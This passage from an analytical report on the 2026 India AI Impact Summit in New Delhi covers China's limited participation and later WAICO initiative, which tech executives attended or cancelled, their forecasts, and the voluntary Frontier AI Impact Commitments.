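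The argument is good, but the companies had reasons to stay at home. Five major Chinese developers timed upgrades around Lunar New Year, according to International Business Times' *India AI Impact Summit reflects nation's powerful position in digital world*. Zhipu AI released GLM-5 on 11–12 February, and ByteDance and Alibaba followed with Doubao 2.0 and Qwen3.5 shortly before the holiday. India was also an uncertain market for some of them, especially for ByteDance, the developer of TikTok. Indian developers can also download a company's model even if the company has no stand at an exhibition.

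A robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree attracted a great deal of attention at the expo. Galgotias University, an Indian institution, presented the robot as its own and had to leave the exhibition. Perrigo took the episode as a reminder of how much AI computing power, data and talent remains in the United States and China.

### The holiday, the border and the wish to observe

Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, the second day of the summit. In 2025 it fell in late January, well before the Paris summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) quotes a participant who described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent", and attributes this to the clash of dates. The clash convincingly explains the small delegation and the missing companies, because few people want to travel for work during their country's biggest holiday.

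The holiday is a less convincing explanation for Chen's rank. China also sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit, which was in November, when there was no such holiday. It may usually send a vice minister to these summits, in which case Zhang's trip to Paris needs more explanation than Chen's to New Delhi.

Relations with India were still difficult. The two countries dispute their border, which is roughly 3,800 kilometres long, and the day after Chen spoke, India joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative. According to The Asia Group, one of the initiative's aims is to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. Chinese commentators had noticed that India was balancing its ties with China and the United States. ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026) describes a post on the social network Weibo remarking that India had invited China very soon after reaching its agreement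 with the United States.

But many of those commentators welcomed China's participation as good for relations with India. China had also sent a vice premier to the Paris summit, which India co-hosted, when relations were worse. Tension with India therefore doesn't easily explain the lower rank in New Delhi, although a vice premier's visit to France is politically easier than one to India.

IAPS cites reporting from before the summit that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion, which fits Chen's cautious speech. ThePrint's survey of Chinese commentary suggests a reason for this approach. Commentators saw the summit as a bid for visibility by a country that could not yet compete with China in AI, and they listed India's shortages of computing power, good data and senior researchers. If officials shared that view, they had little need to try to impress anyone in New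 Delhi.

### Xi in Shanghai and New Delhi

China was much more active at other meetings later in the year. In May, Chen repeated part of his message at UN headquarters in New York, calling for more cooperation on AI capacity and describing China's approach as open-source, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). After President Trump visited Beijing that month, the Chinese and US governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance (Fortune, 2026).

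The largest effort came at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Xi attended in person for the first time, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026). He announced the creation of WAICO, the organisation that Chen had left out of his speech five months earlier. Representatives of 29 countries, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, had signed its founding agreement the day before, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

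Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and AI centres run with regional groups in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab world (Li, 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). Chen had announced nothing on this scale in New Delhi, though he spoke to much the same audience.

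Kazakhstan sent its prime minister to New Delhi and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, to Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Brazil and Serbia, whose presidents both went to New Delhi, among the reported founders of WAICO. The list is partial, and includes Pakistan but not India. No major Western democracy joined. Graylin, who attended the conference, thinks China intends WAICO to compete with the UN's work on AI, but that their programmes of training and access to computing power are similar enough for the two to cooperate.

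Xi himself later went to New Delhi for the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia. It was held on 12 and 13 September in the same convention centre as the AI summit. The visit was his first to India in seven years (Business Today, *China’s President Xi To Attend BRICS Summit In India*, 2026). Indian sources had expected him to bring about 400 officials, compared with fewer than 200 in 2019 (The Korea Times, *China's Xi likely to visit India with big delegation*, 2026). Xi and Modi discussed the border and trade, and the BRICS declaration supported further cooperation on AI.

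Given these meetings, the best explanation for China's modest effort in February is that it preferred other venues, though the holiday accounts for much of the delegation's small size. Xi's visit also weakens the argument that poor relations with India were to blame, although relations may have improved in the seven months between the two events. India hosted BRICS that year, but China is a founding member and the group adopts its declarations by consensus, whereas the host of an AI summit decides who takes part. Beijing seems to prefer sending its leaders to bodies it helps run, with Paris as the exception. It may already have had this preference in February, when Chen used part of his speech in New Delhi to promote the conference in Shanghai.

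## Company chiefs who came and those who cancelled

The chief executives of three frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, came to New Delhi. On the opening day, Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, published a list of executives expected to attend, and the best-known of them did. The table adds several executives who were not on that list, including the two who cancelled.

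| Executive | Office | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Confirmed |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Confirmed |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Confirmed |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google and its parent company Alphabet | Confirmed |
| Arthur Mensch | Chief executive, Mistral AI | Confirmed |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer, Meta | Confirmed |
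| Brad Smith | President, Microsoft | Confirmed |
| Mukesh Ambani | Chairman and managing director, Reliance Industries | Confirmed |
| Natarajan Chandrasekaran | Chairman, Tata Group | Confirmed |
| Salil Parekh | Chief executive, Infosys | Announced only |
| Jay Puri | Executive vice president, Nvidia | Announced only |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Cancelled 14 February |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft, chair of the Gates Foundation | Cancelled 19 February |

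Mensch runs the French company Mistral, the most prominent European developer at the summit. In his keynote he argued that every government and hospital that relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", as Nolan reported. This was awkward for the American companies on the same programme, because they were offering India services they could withdraw.

Microsoft and Meta sent people just below their chief executives. Smith is president of Microsoft under Satya Nadella, and Wang works for Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. The Asia Group lists Microsoft among the companies whose "CEOs" held talks with Indian leaders, but this probably refers to Smith. Elon Musk's company xAI is on neither Mathrubhumi's list nor The Asia Group's list of companies that made voluntary commitments at the summit, so Musk probably stayed away, though xAI may have sent less senior staff.

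The complaint Jett and Perlo heard, that too few top decision-makers came, also covered business leaders. That is hard to accept for the frontier developers, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all came. It is fairer for Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, whose chief executives did not come, and for the Chinese companies, which were absent.

### Ten minutes each, and a half-empty hall

The programme for 19 February was so full that stars such as Pichai and Altman got only five to twelve minutes each, according to *Modi's chaotic AI summit showed India's clout and constraints* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The News. Wang spoke for about nine and a half minutes, judging by the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026).

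Pichai spoke at the opening ceremony, in front of the national leaders. Perrigo reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis spoke to a hall more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security reasons. Even Ambani, Asia's richest man, had so much trouble getting through security that his speech started late.

There were empty seats even though people wanted to hear the speakers. Keitmaan Bhatti, a student at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, said that technology enthusiasts like him had been eager to wait for the chief executives. He complained in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that the government wanted to impress the executives but not the people who had crossed two states to see them.

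That evening Modi met more than 50 business leaders behind closed doors at the CEO Roundtable, according to IANS's *PM Modi clocks hectic, action-packed day at India AI Impact Summit*. The programme published by PMIndia listed investment, research collaboration, supply chains and AI deployment as the session's topics. In his statement afterwards, published in PMIndia's *PM highlights global commitment to responsible AI at CEO Roundtable* (2026), Modi praised a discussion about "scaling AI responsibly" and mentioned no decisions.

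### The photograph

Modi also called thirteen technology leaders onto the stage that day to mark their commitment to more inclusive and multilingual AI. He took the hands of Pichai and Altman, on either side of him, and urged the whole line to raise their joined hands. Altman and Amodei, who stood next to each other, did not join hands. After a few awkward seconds, both raised their fists instead, according to *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired* (O'Brien, 2026).

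The clip spread quickly as a symbol of the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Less than two weeks before the photograph, Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands*).

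Both men blamed confusion, with Altman saying afterwards that he "wasn't sure what we were supposed to be doing". In an interview released in June, Amodei said that the organisers had changed the order of the line at the last minute and suddenly told everyone to hold hands. He called the summit "extremely disorganised", but added that international summits with heads of state usually are. The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'* reports that opposition Congress politicians shared a clip of the interview, and that a spokesman for Modi's party accused them of leaving out this qualification.

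Amodei's account explains why the two rivals ended up side by side. It is less convincing about why they made fists, because the other eleven people in the line had the same instructions and joined hands.

### Superintelligence soon, language tests for now

Several executives predicted that AI would transform the world within a few years. Altman said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) quotes his speech at length. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work, could arrive within five years. A year earlier he had expected it in five to ten years.

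Amodei described a coming "country of geniuses in the data center", according to Business Today's *AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence In 'Few Years'* (2026). He suggested advanced AI could raise India's economic growth to 25 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for rich countries, and admitted these numbers might "sound absurd".

Altman concluded from his forecast that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He said the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee advanced systems and respond quickly to emergencies. Wang preferred to rely on competition, arguing that a company whose AI is unsafe will lose its customers. Pichai said in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (2026) that governments have a vital role as regulators who set "important rules of the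 road".

None of this appears in what the companies agreed to. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February, as ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reported. The Asia Group names eleven participants: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and the Canadian developer Cohere, with four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They made two voluntary promises:

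- **Usage data.** The companies will study how people use AI in the real economy and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. The purpose is to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity.
- **Languages and cultures.** They will improve the testing of AI systems in under-represented languages and local settings. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) notes that they keep "flexibility" over the tools and evaluation methods they use.

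These promises required little new work from the companies, because some were already doing similar work. When Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office on 16 February, it reported that nearly half of Claude's use in India is for computer and mathematical tasks. It was also working with three Indian organisations on locally relevant evaluations. Meta was supplying datasets in ten Indian languages to a government platform. Better performance in Indian languages would also help all the companies sell their products in India.

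The commitments are still useful. If Altman is even partly right about the pace of change, governments will need good data on which jobs AI is affecting. Amlan Mohanty, who advises the Indian government on AI policy, told Jett and Perlo that the summit took "a very expansive view of what safety means", which included economic disruption. But a company could fully meet both commitments without testing a model for dangerous capabilities, the subject of the companies' promises in Seoul in 2024. Perrigo noticed that the new text did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks.

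Safety specialists disagreed about how significant this was. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome omitted these subjects.

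Safety research featured mainly through Yoshua Bengio's presentation of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI by an international group of experts that he chairs. In an interview with Nolan that week, Bengio, who is Canadian, said that countries that no longer trust their AI supplier should prepare a "Plan B", and warned against a world divided between two dominant powers.

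### Reasons to come to India

The executives also had commercial reasons to make the trip. Altman said India has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, over a third of them students. OpenAI announced it would be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and possibly growing to 1 gigawatt. Tata Group, the consultancy's parent, plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to its employees over several years, beginning with hundreds of thousands at the consultancy.

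India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The Bengaluru office is the company's second in Asia, after Tokyo. Anthropic also agreed with Infosys, another large Indian IT company, to build AI agents for regulated industries, starting with telecoms. These agents would handle multi-step tasks such as processing insurance claims. Business Today (2026) reported that Amodei told his audience he had spent the previous few days meeting Indian developers and businesses.

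Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) describes the summit as a showcase for American technology companies. However, The Asia Group notes that Google was restating an existing plan for a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, and that Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global South by 2030 also predated the summit.

Two Indian conglomerates made the largest pledges. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology within two years. If Reliance and Adani spend at an even pace, they will supply only about a quarter of that amount in those two years.

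Perrigo reported that the speeches made little mention of the risk to India's own technology workers from the coding tools that the executives were promoting. Altman did acknowledge that AI would disrupt current jobs, saying that "it'll be very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models), but he was optimistic about new jobs in the long run. Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two of the largest employers of India's technology workers, had just become partners of the companies selling the coding tools.

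### Jensen Huang, 14 February

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, announced on the Saturday before the summit that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was "unable to travel to India at this time" because of "unforeseen circumstances". It said that Jay Puri would lead a senior delegation in his place, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Cancels Visit to India AI Impact Summit*. Hsiao notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang skips India AI Impact Summit citing unforeseen circumstances* that the company gave no more detailed reason.

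Illness is the most likely reason that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, cancelled. Vishal Dhupar, the company's managing director for South Asia, gave this explanation, according to *Bill Gates pulls out of India's AI summit at the last minute* (Nolan, 2026), although Nvidia's written statement did not mention it.

Huang's absence embarrassed the organisers, who had promoted him early as a speaker. He cancelled two days before the opening-day queues and confusion, so his absence shows little about the summit's quality. It is also weak evidence that Nvidia had lost interest in India, because during the week the company announced work with Indian cloud providers, manufacturers and investors, including a plan for Yotta to install about 21,000 of its newest chips. These announcements also show that a company could do business in New Delhi without its chief executive there. The chief executives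 who came probably also valued the publicity and the meeting with Modi.

### Bill Gates, 19 February

Gates was already in India when the summit began. Mathrubhumi ran a headline on 16 February about his arrival in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. On 17 February government sources told the Press Trust of India that he would not attend, but the Gates Foundation told the same agency that he would give his keynote as scheduled. The Wire reported both statements. He withdrew on the morning of 19 February, hours before he was due to speak.

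The foundation said Gates withdrew "to ensure the focus remains on the AI Summit's key priorities". It did not mention Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender, but press reports linked the withdrawal to renewed scrutiny of Gates's contacts with him. In January the US Department of Justice had released emails suggesting that the two men met several times after Epstein left prison. Gates has said that the meetings were about philanthropy and that he regrets them.

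The emails had also caused unease inside the foundation. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told staff on 5 February that he felt "somewhat sullied" by any association between Epstein and their work (Angelo, 2026, *As Gates' Epstein connection unnerves staff*). The foundation said Ankur Vora, president of its Africa and India offices, would speak instead of Gates (South China Morning Post, *Bill Gates backs out of India AI Impact Summit speech*).

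The stated and reported reasons are consistent, since a speech by Gates would have drawn questions about Epstein. The conflicting reports of 17 February suggest that some Indian officials expected or wanted him to stay away, but those officials may only have heard about doubts within the foundation. Either way, the problem concerned Gates personally. His absence is not evidence of Microsoft's view of the summit, because he no longer runs the company and Smith was there to represent it.

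### Company chiefs beside heads of government

Critics objected to the companies' prominence, which was also part of Alondra Nelson's complaint about the exclusion of civil society. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, told Nolan that anyone who saw only the photo opportunities would think the summit was about "Silicon Valley's Impact in India". António Guterres made a similar point from the stage, saying the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires".

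Civil society groups held their main gathering in New Delhi as a separate event on the eve of the summit. Even this event was not fully independent of the industry. Global Network Initiative's *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* lists Google and Amazon among its sponsors and community partners.

In response, the organisers pointed to the summit's openness to the public. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology and also attended the Bletchley and Paris summits, accepted that New Delhi included more voices but told Axios that "voices alone aren't enough". She wanted each summit to build on the last with concrete steps, and some way to hold governments and companies to them. Surman also saw a better side to the week in the interest that countries and communities showed, away from the cameras, in building their own open-source AI.

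The companies did not have quite the same standing as governments. The planned programme for the Leaders' Plenary included no company executives, and only governments and international organisations endorsed the Declaration. But the executives joined Modi at the opening ceremony and in a prominent photograph, and then had a private session with him. Their access was much closer to that of the visiting ministers than to that of civil society.

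There is a practical case for giving them that access, because few governments could learn much about the most advanced models, or influence them, without the companies that build them. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told Perrigo that the central problem is getting countries and companies "around the same table". Neither point explains why civil society groups could not have joined the same discussions.

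France also treated company chiefs this way. In June, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and other companies to the G7 summit in Évian, where they discussed regulation and AI infrastructure with national leaders over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented for the G7 and trace the approach to the Paris AI summit of 2025.
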